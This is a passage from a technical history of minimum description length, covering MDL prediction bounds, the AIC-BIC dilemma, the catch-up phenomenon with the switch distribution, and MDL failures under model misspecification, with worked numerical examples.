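Ordinary two-part MDL selects a probability distribution rather than a program, so it avoids the rounding to powers of 1/2. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, consider a finite or countable list of hypotheses, each with a weight w corresponding to a name of log(1/w) bits. Hypothesis P scores wP(x) on the data x, and the two-part code selects the hypothesis with the highest score, written B(x). They distinguish three ways of turning B(x) into a forecast.

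Static MDL selects the winning hypothesis for the data so far, x, and uses its forecast. Dynamic MDL selects a new winner for each possible next symbol a, and its forecast for a is B(xa)/B(x). Hybrid MDL selects winners in the same way but leaves the weights out of the forecast, dividing the probability that the new winner assigns to xa by the probability that the old winner assigns to x.

The coin with a bias of either 1/3 or 2/3 shows the difference. Suppose that before any tosses the 1/3 coin has weight 0.6 and the 2/3 coin has weight 0.4, so the best score is 0.6. If the first toss is heads, the 2/3 coin has the best score, 0.4 · 2/3 = 0.267. If it is tails, the 1/3 coin has the best score, 0.6 · 2/3 = 0.4.

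| Forecaster | Heads | Tails | Heads, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static MDL | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Dynamic MDL | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Hybrid MDL | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Mixture | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.467 |

Static MDL is by far the most common method in practice, even though it takes no account of the second coin and dynamic MDL takes some. Training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting and then forecasting with the trained network is an approximate form of static MDL.

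Hybrid MDL has the weakest guarantees of the three methods. Suppose one hypothesis, with weight 2/3, is a fair coin. Under the other, with weight 1/3, the first symbol is always 1 and the rest are fair tosses. After a first 1, their scores are equal and stay equal, because both give every later symbol probability 1/2. Static and dynamic MDL both forecast 1/2. If the tie-breaking rule alternates between the hypotheses, the hybrid forecast alternates between 1/4 and 1.

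Always breaking ties in favour of the hypothesis with the larger weight fixes this example, but Poland and Hutter constructed others in which the winner changes forever without any ties. In one, the source is a fair coin, and the probability that the winner never settles is at least 3/4. They also proved that the winner settles with probability one if every hypothesis treats the symbols as independent and gives each symbol a probability that is either zero or at least some fixed minimum.

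The hypothesis that selection settles on need not be the true one. Suppose the true hypothesis, with weight 1/8, predicts an endless run of 0s, and a rival with weight 7/8 gives a 1 the probability $2^{-t}$ at step t. The rival's probability for the whole run of 0s never falls below 0.288, so its score (weight times probability) stays above 0.25, while the true hypothesis's score stays at 1/8. The rival's forecasts still converge very quickly to the right ones.

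### Where the bound of 1/w comes from

Solomonoff's theorem bounds the mixture's total expected squared error by ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source. Poland and Hutter proved finite bounds for MDL too, but these are of the order of 1/w. The total error is at most 1/w + ln(1/w) for rescaled dynamic MDL, 8/w for dynamic MDL without rescaling, and 21/w for static MDL. If the true source has a 20-bit description, so that w = 2^-20, the bound is 13.9 for the mixture, about a million for rescaled dynamic MDL, and about 22 million for static MDL.

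The proof for rescaled dynamic MDL starts like Solomonoff's, and the step where it departs from his is the source of the 1/w. Let P be the true source, and suppose that every hypothesis on the list is a proper probability distribution. The squared error of a forecast is at most its expected extra log loss in nats. The rescaled forecast of a is B(xa) divided by the sum of B(xb) over all symbols b, so the extra log loss when a occurs splits into two parts:

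$$\ln\frac{P(a\mid x)}{B(xa)/B(x)} \;+\; \ln\frac{\sum_b B(xb)}{B(x)}.$$

The first part adds up along the sequence to at most ln P(x) − ln B(x). The best score, B(x), is at least the true source's score, wP(x), so the total is at most ln(1/w). So far, the bound is the same as for the mixture.

The second part is the price of rescaling. Since ln u ≤ u − 1, its expected value at one step is at most

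$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{\sum_b B(xb) - B(x)}{B(x)} \;\le\; \frac1w \sum_x\Big(\sum_b B(xb) - B(x)\Big),$$

where x runs over all strings of the current length. The inequality uses P(x)/B(x) ≤ 1/w again. It also needs the expression in brackets to be non-negative, which it is, because the current winner's scores on the continuations already add up to B(x). Now let S(t) be the sum of B over all strings of length t. The last sum is S(t) − S(t − 1), and adding up over all steps leaves S(n) − S(0). No best score exceeds the mixture's probability for the same string, so S(n) is at most 1, and the total for the second part is at most 1/w.

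For the mixture, the second part is zero because the probabilities of the continuations of x add up exactly to M(x). For MDL, the scores of the continuations add up to more than B(x) whenever different next symbols would make different models the best. Poland and Hutter get the bound for static MDL by showing that its forecasts differ from the dynamic ones by a total of at most 3/w, and then combining the two errors.

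Each bound is finite, so the forecasts of static and dynamic MDL converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The bounds apply to squared error. Static MDL has no such guarantee for log loss, because it may select a hypothesis that assigns probability zero to the next symbol, even when the true source is on the list.

### A thousand hypotheses and a run of 1s

Bounds can be far too pessimistic, so Poland and Hutter gave an example in which the error really is of order 1/w. With N = 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight, each has a 10-bit name. The true hypothesis predicts that every symbol is a 1. The other 1,023 are rivals, and rival k predicts 1s before symbol k and 0s from symbol k onward, for k from 1 to 1,023.

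The data are 1s throughout, so one rival drops out at each step. At step t there are 1,025 − t hypotheses left, and exactly one of them forecasts a 0. The mixture therefore gives a 0 the probability 1/(1,025 − t), which is 1/1,024 at the first step and still only 1/25 at the thousandth. Its squared error, counted for both symbols, adds up to

$$2\left(\frac{1}{1024^2} + \frac{1}{1023^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{2^2}\right) \approx 1.29.$$

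Dynamic MDL compares the best score if the next symbol is a 1 with the best score if it is a 0. Both are 1/1,024, because every remaining hypothesis is deterministic and all the weights are equal. After rescaling, the forecast is 1/2 for each symbol, with a squared error of ¼ + ¼ = ½. This continues for 1,023 steps, until only the true hypothesis remains, and the total squared error is 511.5. In log loss, the totals are 10 bits for the mixture and 1,023 for dynamic MDL.

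With equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture counts how many predict a 1 and how many predict a 0. Dynamic MDL uses only one hypothesis for each outcome, so it scores the two outcomes equally even if a thousand hypotheses predict a 1 and only one predicts a 0.

Static MDL's total error depends on how it breaks ties, since all surviving hypotheses have the same score. If ties go to the true hypothesis, it makes no errors. If ties always go to the rival that is about to switch, static MDL forecasts a 0 with certainty at each of the 1,023 steps and is wrong every time. Each mistake has a squared error of 2, so the total is 2,046. Choosing at random among the survivors gives an expected total of about 13. The bad case does not need exact ties, because giving very slightly more weight to rivals that switch earlier has the same effect.

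Wallace and Dowe's expectation holds in this example, but only from step 1,024. Until then, the true explanation has no more weight than any other explanation that still fits the data.

The equal weights cause this problem. Suppose instead that a code gives the all-1s hypothesis a one-bit name, and so half the weight, and divides the other half equally among the rivals. Static MDL then makes no errors if all the symbols are 1s, and only one if a rival is true. The total error of dynamic MDL on the run of 1s falls to about 0.002. Poland and Hutter conclude that, in general, hypotheses and weights must be chosen more carefully for MDL than for the mixture. The mixture's bound holds for any weights and depends on them only through the logarithm of the true source's weight.

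### Coins with a fixed bias

The rivals in that example all change their behaviour at some point. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, showed that the total error can be of the order of 1/w even when every hypothesis treats all symbols alike, as a coin of fixed bias does. In their example, the true coin is fair, the rivals have biases 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before, and all the weights are equal. The total squared error of static MDL, counted for heads only, is then at least (1/w − 5)/84. With $2^{20}$ coins this bound is about 12,500, while the mixture's total is at most 6.9.

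A rough calculation shows why the error grows in proportion to the number of rivals. It takes about 1/d² tosses to tell a fair coin from a rival whose bias differs from 1/2 by d. Until then, the rival is selected for some fixed fraction of the tosses, and each of those tosses adds an error of d². Each rival therefore adds about the same total error, whatever its d.

But nearly all of this error comes very late. In a million tosses a forecaster can rule out rivals down to a distance of about 0.001 from the fair coin, and only about nine of the $2^{20}$ lie farther away than that. The rest are so close to fair that confusing them with the fair coin barely affects any single forecast. Poland and Hutter proved that after n tosses the expected error of the next forecast is at most of the order of log(1/w)/n, so the bound grows with the length of the true coin's name rather than with 1/w. For coins,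 then, the total error can be huge even though the error at each step is small. This does not hold for sources in general. In the example with the run of 1s, the error stays at 1/2 for a thousand steps.

The total error can also be small if the other candidate biases are not clustered around the true one. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) gives a condition under which the total is at most a constant times the description length of the true bias. The condition is that candidates with a given description length lie at least a minimum distance from the true bias, and this distance may shrink exponentially as the descriptions get longer.

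A natural code that meets the condition allows only biases that are fractions with finitely many binary digits, and gives each a name at least as long as its number of digits. In one such code, the bias 3/8 (0.011 in binary) has a 7-bit name. In simulations with this code, the total error was at most half the name length, or 3.5 for this coin. The constant in the proof is far larger, although Poland and Hutter suspect that 16 would be enough. The total error also stays small when the list has only a few hypotheses, because it is then at most of the order of the number of hypotheses plus the length of the true one's name.

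Using shortest programs as names does not remove the difficulty. Poland and Hutter built a universal machine that reads the first N bits of its input as the name of a coin. If the bits are all 0s, the coin is fair. If they are all 1s, the machine passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine. Every other pattern names one of the biases crowded near 1/2. With N = 20, the total error for a fair coin is again about 12,500 or more. It is hard to state a rule that would exclude this machine, although it looks contrived, because a program that translates between it and the ordinary machine needs only a small number of bits.

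### What speaks for a single model

The most common reason to forecast from one model is that it takes less computation. Static MDL searches the list once and then needs only the selected hypothesis. Dynamic MDL has to search again for every possible next symbol, and the mixture needs the forecasts of all hypotheses with non-negligible weight. Poland and Hutter note that even a sophisticated approximation of the mixture often takes a lot of computation. They also note that practitioners usually only approximate MDL too, because their search ends at a hypothesis that is better than its neighbours but not always the best on the list.

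Convergence also holds for more than squared error. Consider decisions with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, and let L be the expected total loss of someone who knows the source. Poland and Hutter proved that someone who acts on static MDL has an expected total loss of at most

$$L + 2\sqrt{42\,L/w} + 42/w.$$

The extra loss per step therefore goes to zero, but the bound becomes informative only after many steps. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the last term alone is 43,008, and a forecaster cannot lose that much in fewer than 43,008 steps. The theorem also covers classification, in which each forecast of a label depends on an input.

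For smooth families, such as all coins of unknown bias, the advantage of the mixture nearly disappears. Poland and Hutter note that the total error of both methods grows like the logarithm of the sample size, given independent data and a reasonable prior. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the best-fitting coin forecasts heads with probability 0.6, and the mixture with Jeffreys' prior forecasts 0.599. In these families the hypotheses that remain plausible all forecast nearly the same thing, so averaging them changes little. In the example with the run of 1s, the remaining hypotheses agree on everything so far, but then one of them forecasts the opposite of the rest.

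The dispute is about two-part MDL, because forecasting with a one-part code, such as the Bayesian code, already uses a mixture of the hypotheses in a model.

But forecasting from only the selected model can ignore another model that is almost as well supported, the same problem that arose with the hypotheses in the run of 1s. After the 60 heads, MDL selects the fair coin over the free bias by less than a bit, so the two models are as close to a tie as those hypotheses were. The fair coin gives a forecast of 0.5, while weighting the two models by their code lengths gives about 0.54.

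## 2005 to 2018: finding the true model against forecasting well

If the coin that gave 60 heads in 100 tosses really leans towards heads, the observed proportion would probably give better forecasts than the fair coin that MDL selects. The same thing happens with any small effect, because a rule strict enough to settle on the right model in the long run keeps the simpler model for some time after the larger one has started to forecast better. Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that this conflict between finding the true model and forecasting well is general.

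### A mean close to zero

Suppose we have 1,000 measurements from a bell curve with variance 1 and a true mean of 0.05. One model fixes the mean at 0 and the other leaves it free. If the average of the measurements is $\bar x$, freeing the mean shortens the code for the data by $n\bar x^2/2$ nats. BIC, and MDL in its ½ log n form, add a penalty of ½ ln n for the free mean, so they free it only if

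$$n\bar x^2 > \ln n = 6.9.$$

The threshold for AIC is 2. The quantity $n\bar x^2$ is the square of the sample average's distance from zero in standard errors. BIC therefore selects a nonzero mean only when the average is at least 2.63 standard errors from zero, and AIC only when it is at least 1.41 standard errors away. The true mean is 1.58 standard errors from zero, so BIC keeps the mean at zero in 85 per cent of samples and AIC in 43 per cent.

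A forecaster who keeps the mean at zero has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. One who uses the sample average has an expected squared error of 1/n = 0.001. The extra log loss per forecast, in nats, is half the squared error, which comes to 0.0018 bits for the first forecaster and 0.0007 bits for the second. The table gives the expected squared error, in thousandths, for several rules.

| Rule | True mean 0 | True mean 0.05 |
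|---|---|---|
| Always use zero | 0 | 2.5 |
| BIC | 0.07 | 2.5 |
| Test at the 5 per cent level | 0.28 | 2.1 |
| AIC | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Always use the sample average | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the true mean is 0.05, BIC does no better than always setting the mean to zero. Nearly all the samples in which it estimates the mean from the data have an average above 0.083, and those averages are typically about as far from the true mean as zero is.

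More data will fix this case. The sample average forecasts better than zero from 400 observations on. AIC selects the model with a free mean in at least half of all samples from 800 observations on, and BIC does so from about 3,200. But a mean of 0.03 or 0.01 would cause the same problem at larger sample sizes. With 1,000 observations, BIC does worst when the mean is about 0.08, where its expected error is four times that of the sample average. With a million observations, it does worst when the mean is about 0.0034, where its expected error is 7.7 times that of the sample average. AIC's worst expected error is 1.65 times that of the sample average at every sample size.

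### Yang's theorem

A rule is consistent if, for any fixed source, it eventually selects the smallest model that contains that source. A rule is worst-case optimal in rate if, at each sample size n, its worst-case error, meaning its largest error over all sources, is at most a constant times the smallest worst-case error that any method could achieve. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, that smallest error shrinks like 1/n.

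Yang proved that no rule has both properties. He considered linear regression with normal noise and measured the squared error at the predictor values in the sample. The theorem applies when the candidates include two nested models that meet certain conditions. The larger must contain a direction that the smaller lacks, and the average squared size of that direction over the sample must stay between two positive bounds as the sample size n grows. The smaller must also contain a function found only in candidates that include the whole smaller model. Under these conditions, n times the worst-case error of any consistent rule grows without limit.

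We can see why in the case of a normal mean. Suppose a rule either fixes the mean at zero or estimates it from the data, and that when the true mean is zero, it wrongly chooses to estimate it in one sample out of 100. By a standard result on tests, if the true mean is instead three standard errors from zero, the rule can choose to estimate it in at most 75 per cent of samples. If the false alarm rate is one in 10,000, the limit falls to 24 per cent, and for one in a million it is 4 per cent. A consistent rule has a false alarm rate that goes to zero as the sample grows, so it eventually fixes the mean at zero in nearly all samples even when the true mean is three standard errors away. Its squared error there is then close to 9/n. The same argument works for means ten or a hundred standard errors away, so the worst-case error eventually exceeds any multiple of 1/n.

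Averaging the two models does not help. If the average of the 1,000 measurements is 0.05, the free-mean model needs 2.2 more nats than the zero model to describe the data, and weighting by code length gives it about 10 per cent of the weight. The averaged estimate of the mean is then 0.005, with a squared error of 0.0020. Any weights that settle on the zero model when the mean is zero must also settle on it when the mean is a few standard errors away, because the samples in the two cases are too similar. Grünwald and Roos report that Yang proved the same conflict arises when forecasts come from model averaging.

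AIC, by contrast, forecasts well but is not consistent, as the example of the fair coin showed. Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, goes through Yang's argument and states the bound for AIC. If the true model has m parameters, the worst-case error is at most a constant times m/n, provided the list does not contain too many models of the same size.

With only two models, always using the sample average satisfies the worst-case criterion without selecting anything, and its worst-case error is smaller than AIC's. AIC has a lower error only when the mean is at or very near zero. Its advantage is clearer when the list of models is long and does not include the truth, as when polynomials have to approximate an exponential function. AIC then raises the degree at the right pace as the sample grows, while BIC and MDL raise it too slowly.

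### When does each criterion forecast better?

This leads to a common rule of thumb that BIC is the better choice when the true model has finitely many parameters and is on the list, and AIC is better when it is not. In *Prediction/Estimation with Simple Linear Models*, Yang (2006) disputes this rule even for a regression with a single slope. The rule fails in the example of the mean, where the true model is on the list and has one parameter, yet AIC has the smaller error at 1,000 observations. Yang also found that the usual test at the 5 per cent level is a poor way to choose a model for estimation.

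*Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes regressions in which more data do not correct BIC's choice. The larger of two models predicts new data better, but every consistent criterion, including BIC, eventually chooses the smaller. This can happen when a predictor matters only for the early observations. Suppose the squares of its effects over the whole sample sum to 4, in units of the noise variance. For new measurements at the same predictor values, leaving it out adds 4 to the total squared error, while estimating its coefficient adds 1. Before the penalty, including the predictor shortens the code by about 2.5 nats however many observations follow, and BIC's penalty of ½ ln n exceeds that from 149 observations on.

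*Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) develops an index, computed from the data, for judging whether a model on the list is practically true. If the index is right, using it to choose between AIC and BIC gives forecasts about as good as those from the better of the two, whether or not such a model is on the list, once the sample is large. This is compatible with Yang's theorem because the guarantee holds for a fixed source as the data accumulate. For a mean a few standard errors from zero, we cannot tell from the data which case we are in.

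### Kearns and colleagues' experiment

In the cases described so far, MDL erred by choosing models that were too small. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, found a problem in which it chose models that were far too large. They divided the interval between 0 and 1 into 100 equal segments with alternating labels 0 and 1, drew points at random from the interval, and flipped each point's label with probability 0.2. A hypothesis of complexity d is a function that switches between 0 and 1 at most d times. For each d, a program found the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample, and a model selection method then chose d. They measured the result by the generalization error, the probability that the chosen hypothesis mislabels a new point.

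Their version of MDL uses a two-part code. For m examples, the writer states at which of them the hypothesis switches and then which labels it gets wrong. If H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), the total length is about

$$m\,H\!\left(\frac{d}{m}\right) + m\,H(\text{fraction of labels wrong}).$$

Kearns and colleagues compared this with Vapnik's guaranteed risk minimization, which adds a penalty based on a bound on the gap between training error and true error. Their third method was hold-out cross-validation, which fits the hypotheses to 90 per cent of the examples and picks the one with the fewest errors on the other 10 per cent. Sample sizes ran from 1 to 3,000.

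| Examples | Lowest generalization error | What MDL did |
|---|---|---|
| Up to almost 1,000 | MDL | Fitted every label, with more than 100 switches |
| About 1,000 to 2,500 | Vapnik's method | Still fitted every label, and its error stopped falling |
| Above about 2,500 | All three similar | Chose close to 100 switches |

Cross-validation's performance was between that of the other two methods up to about 2,500 examples. After that, it did slightly worse than Vapnik's method because the number of switches it chose never quite settled at 100.

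We can reproduce the overfitting by counting bits. With 2,000 examples, describing the labels with the true function takes about 573 bits for its 100 switches and 1,444 for the 400 flipped labels. The total of 2,017 is more than the 2,000 bits needed to list the labels outright. A hypothesis that fits every label has about 676 switches and takes only 1,846 bits, so MDL selects it, although it reproduces the noise and will mislabel about one new point in five. With 4,000 examples, the true function takes about 3,562 bits and the overfitted one 3,656, so MDL selects the true complexity.

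More noise lengthens the period of overfitting. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, MDL was still fitting every label at 15,000 examples. But when there are 25 examples per segment and hardly any noise, flipping a few more labels can move MDL from the overfitted hypothesis to the right one.

Changing the weight of the penalty did not solve the problem. When Kearns and colleagues increased MDL's penalty, it chose too few switches at small sample sizes. When they halved the penalty in Vapnik's method, its error at small sample sizes fell, but as the sample grew it overfitted for longer than MDL did. They also proved that any method that chooses d using only d/m and the training error has a large error on at least one of two kinds of problem, while cross-validation has a small error on both.

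This is good evidence that cross-validation is a safe choice for labelling new cases correctly. It is weaker evidence against MDL, since Kearns and colleagues tested only one two-part code, on a task scored by the number of errors and not by log loss. In the code that failed, describing an isolated wrong label as a pair of switches takes about as many bits as describing it as a mistake. With a small sample of 500 examples and a true count of 100 switches, MDL chose about 200 and Vapnik's method about 40. MDL's forecasts were better, so overestimating the complexity did less harm here than underestimating it.

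### The catch-up phenomenon

*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) explains why MDL is slow to select a larger model. The larger model's early forecasts are worse because it has more parameters to estimate. By the time it starts to forecast better, its total loss is much higher than the smaller model's, and MDL doesn't select it until it has made up the whole difference.

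They showed this by forecasting the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with a first-order and a second-order Markov chain. Each model was a Bayesian mixture over the chain's parameters with a uniform prior. The second-order chain has many more probabilities to learn. For about the first 100,000 characters, the first-order chain forecast better and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. After that the second-order chain forecast better, but its total loss remained higher until about character 310,000.

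In between, the second-order chain saved 40,000 bits over 210,000 characters, or 0.19 bits per character. Someone choosing a model by code length would have used the worse forecaster throughout that stretch, as would someone averaging the two chains, because a model that is 40,000 bits behind has a weight of about $2^{-40000}$. The usual guarantee for the mixture is relative only to the better of the two chains, and a forecaster who switched to the second-order chain at character 100,000 would have done 40,000 bits better than either.

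The two chains are crude models of English, as van Erven and colleagues point out, and a better model would beat both. The same pattern can arise in data other than novels. In the example of the mean, the zero model forecasts better for the first 400 observations, and the free-mean model does after that.

### The switch distribution

The remedy is to forecast with the simple model first and with the complex one later. Nobody knows in advance when to change, so the forecaster averages over all possible times. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be universal distributions for the simple and the complex model, and let π(t) be a prior probability for changing just before observation t. For two models, the switch distribution is

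$$P_{\text{sw}}(x^n) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \pi(t)\; P_0(x^{t-1})\; P_1(x_t,\dots,x_n \mid x^{t-1}).$$

If t is larger than n, the change has not happened yet and all the forecasts come from $P_0$. The forecasts of $P_1$ depend on all the earlier data, including those from before the change.

The price of not knowing the best time is small. By the same argument as for Solomonoff's mixture, for every t up to n

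$$-\log P_{\text{sw}}(x^n) \le -\log P_0(x^{t-1}) - \log P_1(x_t,\dots,x_n\mid x^{t-1}) + \log\frac{1}{\pi(t)}.$$

With π(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), the last term is about 2 log t, which is 33 bits for a change at character 100,000 of Wilde's novel, compared with a saving of 40,000 bits. Allowing changes only at observations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probability 1/((i + 1)(i + 2)) for observation $2^i$, reduces this term further. A change at observation 131,072 then adds 8.4 bits, and in general the term grows like 2 log log n. With this restriction, the forecaster may have to change somewhat earlier or later than would be ideal.

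In the experiment, the switch distribution followed the first-order chain at the start and the second-order chain almost as soon as that became better. The general version allows any number of switches among any number of models, and its running time is proportional to the number of observations times the number of models. After each observation, the algorithm multiplies every model's weight by the probability that model gave to the observation. It then redistributes a small share of the total weight, about 1/n at step n, among all the models. At character 100,000 the second-order chain therefore has to gain only about 20 bits on the first-order chain before it takes over.

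Such algorithms already existed for sources that change over time, but here the source stays the same and only the best forecaster changes. Van Erven and colleagues made the method consistent by adding a step that permanently exempts part of the weight from redistribution, so that the forecaster can settle on one model for good.

Model selection with the switch distribution works as in ordinary MDL. The complex model is selected if $P_{\text{sw}}$ gives the data a higher probability than $P_0$ does. Using the switch distribution this way does not require believing that the source changed at some point.

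### How it fits with Yang's theorem

Van Erven and colleagues proved that the switch distribution is consistent and that, in several settings, its total loss grows at the slowest possible rate. One such setting is estimating a smooth density with histograms, where the best number of bins grows roughly as the cube root of the sample size n. A rule that always uses that many bins also achieves the optimal rate, but it is inconsistent because it keeps adding bins even when the data are uniformly distributed and one bin is enough. The total loss of an ordinary Bayesian mixture seems to be larger by a factor of $(\log n)^{2/3}$. Van Erven and colleagues did not prove this, but their experiments supported it. They attribute the extra loss to the mixture's delay in moving to more bins each time the sample becomes large enough for them.

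Van Erven and colleagues presented this as a solution to the AIC-BIC dilemma, which seems to contradict Yang's theorem. They conjectured that both results hold because they concern different measures of loss. Their own guarantee covers the total loss over all observations from a fixed source. Learning one parameter already adds about ½ log n bits to that total, so an extra loss of the same order for finding the right model leaves the rate unchanged. Yang's theorem concerns the error at a single sample size, where the optimal rate is 1/n and any extra factor that grows with n worsens it.

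The error at a single sample size remained an open question until van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, settled it for two nested models. They assumed independent observations and models from the exponential family, which includes coins, bell curves and many other standard cases. The prior on the time of the change must allow only powers of two and fall off polynomially in the exponent. They showed that the worst-case error, over sources that stay away from the edges of the parameter range, is at most of the order of (log log n)/n. By Yang's result the factor in front of 1/n must grow without limit, and log log n grows extremely slowly.

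Hannan and Quinn's 1979 criterion has the same rate. It adds c ln ln n nats for the extra parameter and is consistent for c above 1. For the example of the mean, the table gives the worst error as a multiple of 1/n, using the borderline value c = 1.

| Rule | Threshold for $n\bar x^2$ | False alarms | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, any n | 2 | 16% | 1.65 |
| Hannan–Quinn, n = 1,000 | 3.9 | 4.9% | 2.5 |
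| Hannan–Quinn, n = 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 3.1 |
| BIC, n = 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.9% | 4.0 |
| BIC, n = 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.02% | 7.7 |

With a million observations, the Hannan–Quinn rule still picks the larger model in one sample out of 46 when the smaller one is true. It finds the true model in the long run, but very slowly, and this slowness keeps its worst-case error low.

Van der Pas and Grünwald see two reasons to prefer the switch distribution to this simpler formula. It works with forecasters of any kind, even those for which nobody can write down a likelihood. And if the simple model is a single distribution, the guarantee for tests by code length applies to the switch distribution, so a researcher may look at the results before deciding whether to collect more data. They cite a survey in which about 55 per cent of psychologists admitted to doing this. The Hannan–Quinn rule has the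 guarantee only for large samples. The switch distribution also detects smaller effects than an ordinary Bayesian test, with squared distances from the null hypothesis of the order of (log log n)/n rather than (log n)/n.

### Which error matters to whom

The geneticists who counted fruit fly bristles wanted to know which locations on the chromosomes matter. A heavy penalty is sensible for them, because a false location leads to wasted laboratory work and a real location with a tiny effect may not interest them. Someone who has 1,000 measurements and only wants to forecast the next one does not need the correct model. AIC or cross-validation will usually serve that person better than a heavy penalty, as will using the larger model without any selection if it has only one extra parameter. The switch distribution suits a forecaster who starts with no data and incurs a loss on every forecast.

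Consistency also assumes that the true model is among the candidates. Song reports that information theorists object to this because they doubt that any model fully represents reality. Rissanen would have agreed, and van der Pas and Grünwald themselves call consistency a somewhat controversial notion. On this view, BIC finds the smallest model whose shortcomings are not yet detectable in a large sample, which can still be useful to know.

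Yang's theorem rules out a single procedure that both finds the true model and forecasts perfectly, but a researcher can use a separate procedure for each. For example, she can report that 1,000 measurements give no good reason to abandon a mean of zero, and still use the sample average to forecast the next measurement.

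## 2004 to 2019: MDL when every candidate model is wrong

Yang's theorem is about finding the true model, so it assumes one exists. Rissanen thought statisticians should stop assuming this. In *Basics of estimation*, Rissanen (2010) argued that nobody can recover a distribution from a finite sample, so anyone who aims at the truth gets guarantees only for "sufficiently" large samples, without learning how large that is. He compared fitting a model to measuring an object with a yardstick, where the data are the object and their regular features are what we want to measure. He also rejected the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful, calling it meaningless "unless some model is 'true'" (quoted by Grünwald and Roos).

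The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Rissanen's 1989 book, found it curious that Rissanen rejected the idea of true distributions and true models but was willing to trust his data.

Even if there is no true distribution, MDL can guarantee a forecaster small regret on any data, but only under log loss and only for the forecasts of a mixture. Many forecasters have to announce a label or a number, and they care how often or how far they are wrong. Others use the single hypothesis that MDL selects. In 2004 Peter Grünwald and John Langford showed that these forecasters may not end up with the best of the wrong hypotheses, however much data they have.

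### Lucky classifiers

A classifier gives each case one of two labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". People often use the kind of two-part code that Kearns and colleagues tested, which encodes the classifier and then its mistakes. Using such a code amounts to assuming that mistakes are equally likely in every case. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a data source that violates this assumption.

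Their list contains one good classifier, which is wrong in, say, 20 per cent of cases, and infinitely many bad ones, each wrong in 30 per cent. Each case is hard with probability 0.6 and easy otherwise. The bad classifiers all get the easy cases right, and on the hard ones each guesses independently with a fair coin.

In 1,000 cases, about 600 are hard. A given bad classifier guesses all of them correctly with probability $2^{-600}$, but the list is infinite, so we can expect to find one that does so among roughly the first $2^{600}$. Identifying it takes about 616 bits in Rissanen's code for whole numbers, and it makes no mistakes on these cases that would need further bits. The good classifier takes very few bits to identify, but stating which 200 labels it gets wrong takes about 717. MDL therefore selects the lucky bad classifier, which will mislabel 30 per cent of new cases. With 10,000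 cases, a different bad classifier is the lucky one, but it still needs only about 0.6 bits per case and the good classifier 0.72, so the error stays at 30 per cent however much data arrives.

In general, if the good classifier's error rate is μ, the construction works for bad classifiers with any error rate below H(μ)/2, where H(μ) is again the number of bits per case needed to state the mistakes. The gap between the two error rates is widest at μ = 0.2, where the bad classifiers' rate can be almost 0.36. Grünwald and Langford proved that a Bayesian vote, which weights each classifier by its posterior probability, does as badly in the limit as the single classifier that MDL selects.

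The log loss guarantee still limits how often the vote can be wrong. Whenever the vote is wrong, the mixture has given the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, and so has lost at least one bit. Because the mixture includes the good classifier, it loses at most about H(μ) bits per case on average. The vote is therefore wrong in at most a fraction H(μ) of cases in the long run. At μ = 0.2 this bound is 72 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent error rate of tossing a coin. The bound is below 50 per cent only if the good classifier is wrong in fewer than 11 per cent of cases.

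The result requires a code that names the kth classifier in only about log k bits, which is close to the shortest possible. If names take twice as many bits, the argument fails at μ = 0.2. It still works at μ = 0.05, but the bad error rate can then be at most 0.072. When every hypothesis on the list is wrong, the choice of code can matter even with unlimited data, whereas almost any code eventually leads to the true distribution if the list contains it.

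Other methods do find the good classifier from the same information. Grünwald and Langford proved this for a rule that minimises the error rate on the sample plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c)) + \ln m}{2m}},$$

where P(c) is the prior probability of classifier c and m is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, the good classifier scores about 0.26 and the lucky one about 0.47.

### Observations that are too easy

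Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in ordinary linear regression. In their simulated data, a coin toss determines whether an observation is easy, meaning that all 50 predictors and the outcome are exactly zero. Otherwise, the predictors take random values, and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four predictors, plus noise with variance 1/20.

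Model p uses the first p predictors and assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, which is the only error. The model with four predictors contains the correct regression function, and its best hypothesis has a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20. The easy observations lie exactly on the correct function, so one would expect them to help the forecaster learn it.

Grünwald and van Ommen forecast with a Bayesian mixture over all the models and their parameters. As data accumulated, the mixture gave most of its weight to models with more and more predictors. Up to about 100 observations, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis, whereas always forecasting zero would have given an error only 1.8 times that of the best hypothesis. In a second experiment, without easy observations and with a noise variance of 1/40 for every observation, the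 same method did very well.

The mixture eventually recovered, but it took longer with 100 predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that the mixture would probably never recover with infinitely many predictors, though no simulation can test this. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had severe problems when used to choose the number of predictors. One standard prior made the mixture work well until the share of easy observations rose.

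### How a mixture beats its members

Suppose a coin is fair, and the only two candidate models give heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. Each candidate loses 1.32 bits per toss on average. A mixture that weights them equally loses only 1 bit, because it forecasts 1/2, a forecast neither candidate can make.

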